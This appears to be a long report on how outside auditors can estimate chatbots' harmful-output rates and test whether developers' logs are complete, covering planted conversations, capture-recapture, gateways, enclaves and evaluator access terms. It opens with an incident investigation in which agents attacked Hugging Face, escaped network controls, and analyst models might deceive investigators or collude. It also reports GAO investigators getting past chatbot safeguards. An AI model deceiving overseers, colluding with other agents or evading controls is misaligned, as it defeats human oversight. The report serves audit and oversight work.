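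The most serious risk was that the analysts might deceive the investigators. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol were examining the evidence, and the same model accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR noticed no lies in the analysis but was not confident that it would have detected them.

These risks affect some findings more than others. People can check a claimed match between a message and an action by reading both, and checking all 93 would be tedious but feasible. A finding that something hardly ever happened is much harder to check. In searches of all the transcripts, the analysis agents found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person to the misconduct, and none in which it tried. If the analysis agents tended to overlook such cases, the investigators would have had few ways to notice.

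#### Scope, objections and the investigators' own view

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, which covered the models, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration, and whether the benchmark contributed to the behavior. The questions did not cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behavior. They also left out OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its own investigation. The investigators could not run new tests on the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it. OpenAI said its own researchers had no access either.

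Critics object that the team was far too small and the period too narrow, since it left out other times agents compromised OpenAI's systems. They also argue that using GPT-5.6 Sol as an analyst would fail catastrophically if models were conspiring with each other. Some critics reject the word "independent" because OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report and can decide whether to invite the same people again. They want a legal duty to admit investigators after serious incidents. Others reply that OpenAI extended the access twice when the first data was inadequate, and that the public knows much more than it would from the company's account alone.

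METR concedes several of these points. It is less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can investigate by hand, and it expects that some of the analysts' errors remain. It also says that it took into account the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future when it made judgments during drafting. But it stands by its conclusions and calls the exercise an excellent precedent. It says a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI assistance.

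The critics' objection about scope rules out using these records to calculate how often OpenAI's agents misbehave, but it does much less to weaken the account of the attack itself.

### Planting test conversations

An auditor can also create the events to trace. The auditor opens ordinary accounts, gets the system to produce harmful outputs, keeps a copy of each conversation, and later looks for them in the developer's log. If the developer drops a share d of its harmful records at random, and the auditor has planted k conversations, the chance that at least one of them is missing is

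1 − (1 − d)ᵏ.

If the developer drops half of its harmful records, five planted conversations reveal it with a probability of 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%. If it drops 5%, the rule of three gives 3 ÷ 0.05, or 60 conversations, for a 95% chance of detection. (The exact minimum is 59.)

| Share of harmful records dropped | Planted conversations needed for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
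| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

These numbers don't depend on how large the service is or how rare harm is, so planting takes much less work than reading the 960,000 conversations in a simple random sample.

The auditor can also use the result to correct the measured rate. Suppose the log shows a harmful-output rate of 0.5 in 10,000, and 30 of 60 planted conversations are missing. Dividing the measured rate by the share that survived, 0.5, gives 1 in 10,000. The 95% interval for the missing share is about 37% to 63%, so the corrected rate could be from about 0.8 to 1.4 in 10,000, even without sampling error in the log. This correction assumes that the developer dropped users' harmful conversations at the same rate as the planted ones.

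One missing conversation is weak evidence of deliberate deletion. If faults lose 1% of records, there is a 45% chance that at least one of 60 planted conversations will be lost. The auditor should therefore also plant harmless conversations from similar accounts. If 6 of 60 harmful conversations are missing but none of 60 harmless ones, all six losses would fall among the harmful conversations by chance only about 1.4% of the time. The deletion might still have an innocent cause, such as a security filter that removes dangerous text, but the log would be unfit for estimating a harm rate.

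A developer can best defeat the test by recognizing the auditor. A new account that immediately asks for malware is suspicious, and a developer could keep all records from suspicious accounts while dropping harmful records from everyone else. The planted conversations therefore need to resemble real ones in topic, length and timing. They also need to include subtle harms, since a developer that drops only what its classifier flags will keep everything the classifier misses.

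The later request for records can also reveal the test. If the auditor asks for 60 conversations by account number, the developer can restore exactly those from a backup. A safer method is to request all records from a long period and search them for the planted wording. The auditor must do this before the retention period ends and leave the planted conversations out of the final count. In the invented service, counting 60 of them would raise the number of harmful conversations by 0.6%.

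Getting a system to produce dangerous material may break the developer's terms of use, so the auditor could agree on the test in advance with a few senior people at the developer who keep it secret from the staff responsible for the logs. This protects against misconduct by those staff, but not by the people who know about the test.

### The GAO's covert tests of four chatbots

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office ran covert tests that resemble planted conversations, though its purpose was to examine whether common chatbots could help someone plan an attack. Investigators tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, using a mass-casualty scenario for two of them and an attack on the electrical grid for the other two. The agency released its report, *Artificial Intelligence*, in November 2026.

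Every platform's safeguards intervened, for example by refusing a request or suspending an account. The investigators got around them and obtained usable information from each platform in less than 12 hours. GAO checked the information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

The result is strong evidence that determined people could get past the safeguards of the time, but it gives no harmful-output rate. The investigators ran only four tests, one for each model, without the developers' knowledge, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. Even if these were random attempts by determined attackers, four successes would be compatible with a success rate anywhere from 40% to 100%, and would not show how many of a chatbot's users make such attempts.

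MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that GAO agreed with Anthropic that the tests captured one point in time, included too few trials for statistical significance, and did not support comparisons among platforms. OpenAI objected that the report did not consistently separate ChatGPT's contributions from information that came from the investigators and outside research. An auditor labeling those conversations would need to determine what ChatGPT contributed before deciding which outputs were harmful.

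The tests also produced a small example of missing records. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* reports that two of the companies removed portions of chat histories after suspicious exchanges, and that the investigators could not determine whether these removals were safety measures or errors. The companies may still have had the full text in their internal logs, which are separate from the histories users see. The investigators knew that material was missing because they had taken part in the conversations, but an outsider who read only the shortened histories might have had no reason to suspect a gap.

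After the tests, OpenAI ran the requests behind 325 of the responses through GPT-6 Astra and said that the newer model generally refused more often or offered safer alternatives. IBTimes UK notes that this was the company's own assessment. An auditor could use the same conversations to test whether OpenAI's log is complete by counting how many of the original responses remain in it. For the test to be fair, the auditor would have to obtain the log before telling OpenAI which conversations were tests.

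### Comparing the log with chats that users donate

Users have many conversations that an auditor might not think to plant. Volunteers can give the auditor copies of their chats, and the auditor can look for each one in the log and compare the wording. This can reveal altered records as well as missing ones. If all of 100 donated chats are in the log and the donations are independent, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 3% on the share of such chats that are missing.

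Collecting conversations at random is inefficient when harms are rare. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the auditor would need about 600,000 donated conversations to get 60 harmful ones. Asking people for conversations that troubled them is much quicker. The auditor can use these to test whether harmful records are missing, but not to estimate the harmful-output rate, because the donors chose them for being bad.

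The copy must also be independent of the log. A user who downloads an archive from the developer may receive it from the same storage the auditor is testing, so a deleted conversation could be missing from both. Screenshots are better, and so is software on the user's device that saves each reply when it appears. A donor can falsify either, so the auditor should treat a single unmatched chat as a lead and look for a pattern across unrelated donors.

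The auditor also has to exclude chats that the developer properly deleted at the user's request or at the end of the retention period. Volunteers will miss some kinds of harm. Someone who used a chatbot to commit fraud is unlikely to donate the evidence, and someone whose delusion a chatbot reinforced may see nothing wrong with the conversation. Planted conversations work better for fraud, but reinforced delusions may take weeks to develop and are hard to imitate.

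### Estimating the total from two overlapping lists

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and then checking how many marked fish appear in a second catch. Auditors can apply this method, called capture-recapture, to two lists of incidents. If the first list contains n₁ incidents, the second contains n₂, and m appear on both, the estimated total is

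N̂ = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m.

Suppose a search of the log finds 400 incidents and users report 50, of which 40 are also in the search results. The search therefore found 80% of the incidents that users reported. If it also found 80% of all incidents, the total is 400 ÷ 0.8, or 500. The two lists together contain 410 different incidents, which leaves an estimated 90 that appear on neither.

The small number of user reports makes the estimate imprecise. A 95% interval for 40 out of 50 is about 66% to 90%. Dividing 400 by these shares gives a total of roughly 445 to 600.

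The method can allow for missing records as well as poor searching. If the developer deletes half of all incident records at random, the search finds 200 incidents instead of 400, including 20 of the 50 that users reported. The estimate is still 200 × 50 ÷ 20, or 500. But a developer that sees the user reports first could lower the estimate by keeping the 40 reported incidents that the search would find and deleting half of the other 360. The search would then find 220 incidents, and the estimate would be 220 × 50 ÷ 40, or 275. Users should therefore send their reports to someone other than the developer, at least until the auditor has a copy of the log.

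The calculation also requires both lists to cover the same period and use the same definition of an incident, and the auditor has to match incidents correctly. A complaint about "the chatbot's advice last week" might refer to any of several conversations. If the auditor misses matches, m is too small and the estimated total is too large.

The hardest assumption to defend is that incidents on one list are no more likely than others to be on the other. In reality, an obvious incident is easier for both users and software to notice. Suppose there were 1,000 incidents, 400 of them obvious and 600 subtle:

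| | Obvious | Subtle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Found by the search | 360 | 40 | 400 |
| Reported by users | 44 | 6 | 50 |
| Expected on both lists | 39.6 | 0.4 | 40 |

The auditor sees only the totals of 400, 50 and 40 and estimates 500 incidents, half the true number. The error comes from combining the two groups, because the lists are independent within each group. Estimating obvious and subtle incidents separately would remove the error in principle, but an expected overlap of 0.4 is far too small to use. A third list, such as incidents that journalists found, could help the auditor check whether the lists are related, but it would not help with incidents that all three sources tend to miss.

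An estimate of 500 is therefore best read as a sign that the search missed some incidents. The lists probably favor the same obvious cases, and if so, the true total is likely higher than 500.

### Giving an outside party the record from the start

A developer can make later tests easier by having its software send a fingerprint, or hash, of each conversation to an outside party as it creates the record. If a hash has no matching record at the audit, the developer has changed the record or no longer has it. Any record that lacks a hash may have been added late. As with a hash chain, though, the developer can leave out a harmful conversation from the start.

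Receipts can reduce this weakness. The outside party signs a receipt for each fingerprint, and the user's software checks that the receipt matches the reply on the screen. If the developer withholds the fingerprints of 5,000 harmful conversations and independent software checks a random 1% of all conversations, about 50 checks should fail, and the chance that none does is negligible. The chance of detecting even one omission falls to about 39% if people in harmful conversations seldom use such software and it checks only 1 in 10,000 of those conversations. Some of the software that checks receipts must be independent of the developer, because the developer could program its own app to ignore missing ones.

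A stronger arrangement is for an outside party to write the log. Requests and replies pass through a gateway that this party operates, and the gateway saves a copy before passing them on. The developer can't leave out a conversation that goes through the gateway, but it could send some traffic by another route, so the auditor would still need to plant conversations or compare the gateway's counts with bills. The outside party also gains access to users' private conversations, unless the gateway encrypts them so that no party can read them alone.

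For agents, the gateway should also record actions that leave the developer's network, so that investigators can compare its records with the agents' transcripts. However, a gateway records only the traffic that passes through it, and METR found that the agents in the Hugging Face attack reached the internet in ways that OpenAI had not intended. When traffic bypasses the gateway, the servers that receive an agent's requests would be a better source, provided their owners kept logs and were willing to share them.

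## What auditors may read and what they may publish

An auditor with a good sampling design and a way to test for missing records still needs permission to read the log and permission to publish the findings. In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they were giving outside evaluators much more access to their companies. But none of the announced tasks includes drawing a random sample of customers' conversations, which an outsider would need to do to estimate the harmful-output rate.

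### Reading, exporting and querying a log

The oldest way to give an auditor access to sensitive data is to bring the auditor to the data. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* gives the example of the US government's Federal Statistical Research Data Centers. An approved researcher enters the building without any electronics, analyzes the data on a secure computer and leaves without the results. Staff review the researcher's code, run it and send the researcher the output.

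An auditor who can read raw records on a developer's premises can draw the sample, read whole conversations, discuss borderline cases with other reviewers and search for planted conversations. The main limit is labor. Six people would need about 16 months to read the 960,000 conversations in a simple random sample, at one minute per conversation. In practice, auditors would also need access to the developer's classifier scores to reduce the reading.

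A developer can instead remove identifying details from a sample and hand it over, as a court ordered OpenAI to do in the New York copyright case. The auditor can then hire as many reviewers as the budget allows, and a second auditor can repeat the labeling. But removing personal details can remove the evidence of harm. Suppose that in 1,000 of the invented service's 10,000 harmful conversations, the chatbot gave out a private person's home address. If software has replaced every address with a placeholder, reviewers can't tell a private home address from a restaurant's, and the measured rate could drop from 1 to 0.9 in 10,000. An exported sample is also nearly useless for finding planted conversations. If the auditor planted 60 and the sample contains 1 in 1,000 records, the sample will probably contain none of them even when the log is complete.

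An auditor can also query the records without seeing them. In OpenMined's design, the developer loads its user log onto a server beside a mock log in the same format. The auditor writes code against the mock log and submits it, and the developer decides whether to run it on the real one. The auditor receives only the approved answer. OpenMined makes PySyft, the software for doing this, so it has an interest in how the method compares with others. A query could return the share of conversations that a judge model flagged, but the auditor can't correct for the judge's false alarms unless the developer also releases some of the text. The developer also sees every query before it runs, so a search for the exact wording of planted conversations would reveal which ones were planted.

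A secure enclave reduces this last problem. It is a chip into which the manufacturer burns a secret key, so only the chip can decrypt what people send it. The chip also produces a hash of the software it runs, so everyone can check in advance what will happen to their data. In August 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) reported a test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside an enclave. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), both sides approved the code before AVERI's encrypted prompts and the model's encrypted weights went in, and only AVERI decrypted and graded its results. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a separate evaluation with its own private prompts.

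Those were tests of a model, but the same method could work for a log. The developer would supply the encrypted records, and the auditor would supply an encrypted rubric and the wording of the planted conversations. The developer would have to load the log before learning what the auditor was looking for, so it could not restore any planted conversations missing from it in time.

However, the chip's proof covers only the software. If the developer left out 5,000 harmful conversations when it loaded the log, the enclave's calculation would be correct for the incomplete log but give half the true rate. The enclave would also need a way for approved reviewers to check the judge's labels without copying the records.

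| Form of access | Can the auditor draw a random sample? | Can people check the labels? | Can the auditor look for planted conversations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw records on the premises | Yes | Yes | Yes, with access to the whole log |
| De-identified export | Only from the exported records | Yes, unless the harm lay in the removed details | Rarely, if the export is a sample |
| Queries the developer runs | Yes, in code | Only if the developer releases text | Yes, but the query reveals them |
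| Secure enclave | Yes, in code | Only with a viewing system | Yes, and can keep them secret |
| Summaries of clusters | No | No | No |

### Clio and Urania

The summaries in the last row come from software that groups similar conversations and describes each group, so analysts can learn how people use a service without reading what they wrote. Anthropic introduced its system, Clio, in 2024. A Claude model first writes a short summary of each conversation's attributes, such as what the user wanted, and is instructed to leave out personal details. Another program converts each summary into a list of numbers, with similar summaries getting similar numbers, and uses these lists to group the summaries into clusters. Claude then titles and describes each cluster and arranges the clusters in a hierarchy. The system drops clusters with too few conversations or accounts, and Claude finally checks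 for descriptions that might identify someone.

The minimum cluster size protects individuals, but it can also hide rare harms. Suppose the minimum is 1,000 conversations and an analyst runs the software on a million conversations from the invented service. Only about 100 of them are harmful, so no cluster of harmful conversations can survive. Running it on all 100 million helps only if the harm is concentrated enough to form a cluster of at least 1,000. Twenty kinds of harm with 500 conversations each would all disappear. A minimum number of accounts could likewise hide 2,000 malware conversations if they all came from a dozen people.

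The clusters may also not match the harms an auditor wants to count. A conversation in which a chatbot encourages a man's delusion about his neighbors resembles an ordinary complaint about neighbors, so Clio might put both under "advice on disputes with neighbors". An auditor could not estimate from the size of that cluster how many conversations encouraged delusions. Clio is more useful for finding unfamiliar kinds of use, which an auditor can then add to the rubric and count in a proper sample.

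Urania, which Google researchers published in 2025, is a similar system with a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy. Take two logs, A and B, that are identical except that one contains an extra conversation. The guarantee is that, for any set of possible outputs,

probability with log A ≤ e^ε × probability with log B + δ,

and the same with A and B exchanged. If ε and δ are small, anyone who sees the output learns almost nothing about whether that conversation was in the log. Urania forms the clusters with an algorithm that adds random noise. It then extracts keywords from the conversations in each cluster, adds noise to the keyword counts and discards the rare keywords. A language model writes the description from the surviving keywords alone, so it never sees a conversation at that stage.

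How rare is too rare depends on the settings. With ε = 1, δ = 1 in 100 million and up to five keywords per conversation, one standard method would discard keywords whose noisy count is below

1 + 5 × ln(5 ÷ (2δ)) ≈ 98.

These settings are illustrative, not Urania's own. If 5,000 of the invented service's 100 million conversations reinforce delusions, a sample of a million has about 50 of them, too few for their distinctive keywords to survive. The full log has enough if the algorithm puts them all in one cluster, but not if it spreads them evenly over 100 clusters.

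Noise distorts a single total much less. Suppose a judge labels every conversation and the developer publishes only the number of harmful ones, with standard differentially private noise at ε = 1. The noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4 conversations, which is trivial for a total of 10,000. If the guarantee has to protect up to 100 conversations from one user, the standard deviation rises to about 141, or 1.4% of the total. That is still tolerable for the whole service, but the same noise is too large to measure the count for a country with 50 harmful conversations. If the auditor asks ten questions under the same overall guarantee, each answer has ten times as much noise.

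So an auditor could count the judge's flags precisely without reading anyone's chats, but the count would include false alarms.

### Anthropic's terms for METR

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that the company had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story, reports that the team has six members. They have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

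Customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of Anthropic's models remain off limits. The French technology site Clubic explains that Anthropic fears leaks about architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic generally tries to share architectural details, after internal approval, if the assessment requires them.

The exclusion of customer data matters most for estimating a harmful-output rate. On a plain reading, it covers the conversations themselves, so METR could study how Anthropic trains its models, how its safeguards work and how it investigates incidents, but could not sample what Claude told its users. METR might still be able to examine monthly totals, or the method behind a rate that Anthropic had calculated. Although it could not relabel the records, this would help it judge whether Anthropic's procedure was sensible.

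METR's rights to publish are much stronger. Anthropic can't veto its findings on risks, incidents or company practices. Anthropic can require redactions, but only in narrow categories that the two defined in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't disclose the redacted material. METR has said its report will describe the limitations of its work, including those on scope and access, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

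Most evaluators will start with less. Anthropic has three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator may criticize |
| Third | Roughly that of an employee | Similar to the second tier |

METR is the only evaluator in the third tier so far. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Clubic reports that newer partners begin with narrower rights while Anthropic checks that they can keep secrets and have the necessary skills and resources.

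Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside large banks, though it concedes that the parallel is imperfect. One important difference is that bank examiners read individual loan files, which are customer records, because they can't judge a bank's lending without them. METR is in much the same position as an examiner who can read every policy manual but no loan files.

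Whether the evaluators are independent is also disputed. METR says it takes no funding from the large AI companies, though it gets free access to their models. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, say it is too close to Anthropic because both have roots in the AI safety movement. The objection is stronger for Accenture, the consulting firm that Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the first phase, and the two have run a joint business group under a partnership from December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. An open letter from a group of evaluators argues that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. In an audit of harmful outputs, two honest reviewers can differ by half over the same records, so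 an auditor with such ties could be lenient on borderline labels without lying.

### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16, announcing agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors may, depending on the task, see model checkpoints (saved versions of a model), source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems and technical documents, and may talk to the responsible staff. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quotes OpenAI as saying the first assessments focus on models "during training and internal use".

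| Assessor | Task | Material it could examine |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | Models, training data, test results, flagged behavior |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, training and test runs, monitoring records |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of alignment tests after training | Models, tests and their results |
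| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training | The internal workings of models |

METR could draw training runs from this material at random and estimate how often the model misbehaved in them, but the result would describe training rather than customers' use of the model. OpenAI's training data may include conversations from users who allow it to train on their chats, but these wouldn't give Apollo a probability sample of the service, because OpenAI selects training data for its usefulness and users who opted out would have no chance of selection.

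One of the four claims Apollo will assess is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Clean transcripts can't prove this or any other claim that no incidents occurred. Apollo could more easily defend an upper limit on how often such attempts occurred in the records it sampled.

The publication terms differ between the assessors. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports, including a list of questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, even evidence behind its conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so. Transluce has six weeks for its first assessment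 and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its main readers are OpenAI's researchers.

Critics say this isn't the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, and will choose which employees Apollo may speak to. Transluce can use only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's task is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. Mowshowitz agrees that OpenAI hasn't met the promise but considers the assessors credible and the investigations valuable. That seems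 fair, since the investigations address questions about training that no study of customer logs could answer.

METR's earlier work inside the companies did not involve customer conversations either. Four developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers the risk from agents that those companies use themselves. None of these projects has produced an outside estimate of a harmful-output rate from a developer's customer log. Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude conversations came closest, but Anthropic staff were among its authors.

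### Who controls the report

Publication terms were in dispute in the weeks before the announcements. According to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, on October 5 Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators publish, though both had said in September that evaluators should be free of it. By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed. The companies worried that evaluators' embedded staff could take secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two AI companies at once.

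Anthropic told Reuters that it wasn't accurate to describe all its discussions as seeking significant control. It said evaluators it has already worked with control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they publish, while it keeps the right to comment on and approve new firms' reports. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over full reports. Its standard practice is to redact confidential information, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. Reuters also saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

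A developer's right to approve reports can bias published rates even if every audit is honest. Suppose auditors repeatedly sample 100,000 conversations from the invented service. They find 10 harmful ones on average, but by chance they might find 6 in one audit and 14 in another. If the developer approves only reports with fewer than 10, about 46% of them will appear, and the published estimates will average 0.73 in 10,000 when the true rate is 1 in 10,000. Readers can't detect this bias from the published reports, because each one describes its own sample correctly. The developer and auditor can largely prevent it by announcing each audit and its publication date before they draw the sample, so that readers notice if a report is missing.

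AI companies can also exert control less directly. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR and Redwood edited the structure, emphasis and tone of their report on the Hugging Face attack after feedback from OpenAI, though they said OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. More than 200 researchers have signed a letter setting out minimum conditions for such work, including independent control of findings and protection from retaliation.

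Redactions are easier to accept if the auditor can describe their effect. METR's Frontier Risk Report states that, except where noted, no company redacted anything important to the report's conclusions. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk in 2025, it had the unredacted version and tried to mark where its own conclusions relied on evidence the public couldn't see.

An estimate of the harmful-output rate should need few redactions. Readers need the definition of harm, the number of records in the sample, the number that were harmful, how the sample was drawn, what the sampling frame left out and how often the reviewers disagreed. None of this reveals a user's words or how the developer trained its model. With a simple random sample, reporting 10 harmful records out of 100,000 doesn't reveal how much traffic the service has. The developer has a better case for withholding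 classifier thresholds, since an attacker could use them to avoid detection. But if it redacts the definition of harm or the list of excluded products, readers can learn little from the published rate.

### Privacy and trade secrets

The strongest privacy objection is that people tell chatbots things they would tell almost nobody else, and they don't write them for an auditor. Users of the invented service have five conversations a month on average. If an auditor reads 960,000 of the 100 million conversations, there is roughly a 1 in 20 chance that a stranger will read at least one of a typical user's conversations.

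Defenders of access can point out that strangers already read such conversations. In September 2026, 404 Media reported that OpenAI had hired hundreds of contractors to rate ChatGPT's answers in real chats, for a program named Project Lily. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* says that reviewers earn over $50 an hour and judge whether replies answer the question or have faults such as flattery and a patronizing tone. Reviewers don't see usernames, and software removes personal details first, but OpenAI admitted that some can get through, especially in shorter chats. Reviewers also reportedly see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which may include location. In many of the chats, the user had asked ChatGPT to keep the conversation secret.

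This weakens any claim that outside reading is technically impossible or unthinkable, but one intrusion doesn't justify another. Consent also differs. Users can turn off the setting that lets OpenAI use their chats to improve its models, though Tom's Hardware notes that it is on by default for consumers and that turning it off doesn't apply retroactively. An auditor who honored that choice would have to leave those users out of the sampling frame, and one who ignored it would read the chats of people who had asked for privacy. The developer could ask users for separate permission for safety audits, but those who agreed might not be typical of all users.

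The auditor can reduce the intrusion by having people read fewer conversations, but this makes the estimate less certain. Suppose a judge model labels the sample of 960,000 inside the developer's systems, and people read only the 1,050 or so flagged conversations and 30,000 of the others. The chance that somebody reads one of a typical user's five conversations falls to about 1 in 640. But even if all 30,000 prove harmless, by the rule of three the harmful rate among unflagged conversations could still be as high as 1 in 10,000, which is as large as the rate the auditor set out to measure. Whatever software they use, reviewers can lower this bound only by reading more private conversations.

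The trade-secret argument is that outsiders could learn how to copy or attack a model. The concern is reasonable, because rivals can train models on another company's outputs, and a business customer's prompts may contain the customer's own secrets. Reuters' sources say that information the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to judging a model's risks, and that this leads to disputes over redactions. The overlap is much smaller in an audit of harmful outputs. The auditor needs prompts, outputs and context, but the developer can withhold details of architecture and training without weakening the audit. If the auditor reads the sample on the developer's premises and takes away only the labels, there is little for a rival to copy.

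### Trading model access against data and computing power

If a developer refuses one kind of access, an auditor may be able to get the same precision from another. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested this idea on three tasks in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*. They simulated the auditor with a probe, a small neural network that makes a judgment about the model under audit using information from that model. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's final output. Higher levels added the model's raw scores and then successive internal layers. They also varied the number of queries and the size of the probe, which represented computing power. If two combinations of these resources give the same accuracy, the auditor can exchange one for the other.

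The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. It used 1,650 small classifiers and 4 to 100 queries per estimate. Data and computing power mattered more than access to the model's internals. In the second task, a developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input, and the probe had to detect the substitution. Access to the internals was decisive, and the layers nearest the input helped most. The third task was to detect lies by four large language models, using 100 to 3,000 queries per model. Access to one internal layer made a crucial difference, while more data and computing power helped modestly. For kinds of lie that weren't in the probe's training data, further access didn't always help, but more computing power still did.

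Goyal and colleagues did not test access to logs, which they name only as something a later study could add. Their fairness task is the most similar to estimating a harmful-output rate, because both involve averages over a population. More data beat deeper access on that task, which suggests that it might also do so when estimating harmful-output rates. But the task used small classifiers trained on synthetic data, and the researchers knew each true gap. An auditor of real logs never learns the true rate, and more computing power can't replace conversations that the developer won't share.

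Still, an exchange rate is a useful idea in negotiations over logs, and stratified sampling already provides an example. With the invented service's classifier scores, the auditor needs only about a seventh as many labels, so a developer that wants outsiders to read as few conversations as possible has a reason to share its scores. The second task also suggests that an auditor who suspects altered records may gain more from looking inside the model than from a larger sample.

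### Access by legal power

METR and the other assessors have received only what companies agreed to share. In the European Union, the AI Act lets the European Commission demand some access from providers of general-purpose AI models, and the Commission has been able to use these powers since August 2, 2026. Article 91 lets it request a provider's documentation and any additional information it needs to assess compliance with the Act. Providers of the most capable models have to assess and reduce systemic risks, so the Commission could plausibly ask them for their harmful-output rates and the methods used to estimate them.

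Article 92 goes further and allows the Commission to evaluate a model if the information it has received is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. This wording suits testing a model better than searching stored conversations, and a provider might well dispute a demand for raw chats. A provider that refuses a valid request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act also requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, so it could learn a company's harmful-output rate without being able to publish all the supporting evidence.

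Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a separate way to get data from platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has designated as "very large". Researchers apply to the national regulator where the company is established. They must show independence from commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and explain why the project needs it. The project must concern systemic risks in the EU or the company's measures against them. If the regulator approves, the company must provide the data. The company can ask the regulator to amend the request if it doesn't have the data or if access would seriously endanger security or confidential information, but it must propose an alternative. Researchers must also commit to making their results public free of charge, whereas AI companies have sought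 approval rights over publication.

This may not cover most chatbot conversations, though it would be an excellent basis for an outside estimate if it did. The Act was written for search engines and for services that spread users' content to the public, and a private exchange with a chatbot does not clearly fit either category. Researchers have a better case if the chatbot is part of a designated social network, or if the Commission treats a chatbot that searches the web as a search engine. Even then, a designation that covered only the search feature would probably let them request only the conversations that used it. The man who spent six weeks asking a chatbot about his neighbors might never have triggered a web search, in which case his conversations would be missing from the sampling frame.

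## Checking a developer's figure or estimating it afresh

When a developer says an outside auditor has checked its harmful-output rate, the auditor may have done any of three jobs. In a method check, the auditor confirms that the developer followed its stated procedure. In a recalculation, the auditor recomputes the figure from the developer's data. In an independent estimate, the auditor chooses the definition of harm, draws a sample from the log and labels it.

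Suppose the invented service has its usual 10,000 harmful conversations in a month, or 1 in 10,000, but the developer publishes a rate of 0.5 in 10,000 because its judge model misses half of them. A method check would find that the developer ran the judge exactly as documented. A recalculation would use the same labels and give 0.5 in 10,000 again. An independent estimate would give about 1 in 10,000. If instead the judge were perfect but the developer had deleted 5,000 harmful conversations before the audit, the independent estimate would also be 0.5 in 10,000.

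| Premise | Method check | Recalculation | Independent estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate has a definition | Confirms that one exists | Confirms that the figure fits it | The auditor chooses it |
| The sample has known chances | Tested if the auditor examines the sampling procedure | Tested if the data include each record's chance | The auditor draws the sample |
| The labels are right | Untested | Untested | The auditor's reviewers label the sample |
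| The records still exist | Untested | Untested | Untested for deleted records |
| The records are complete and unaltered | Untested | Untested | Untested without planted conversations or similar tests |
| The auditor may read and report | Needs documents and staff | Needs the sample data | Needs the log |

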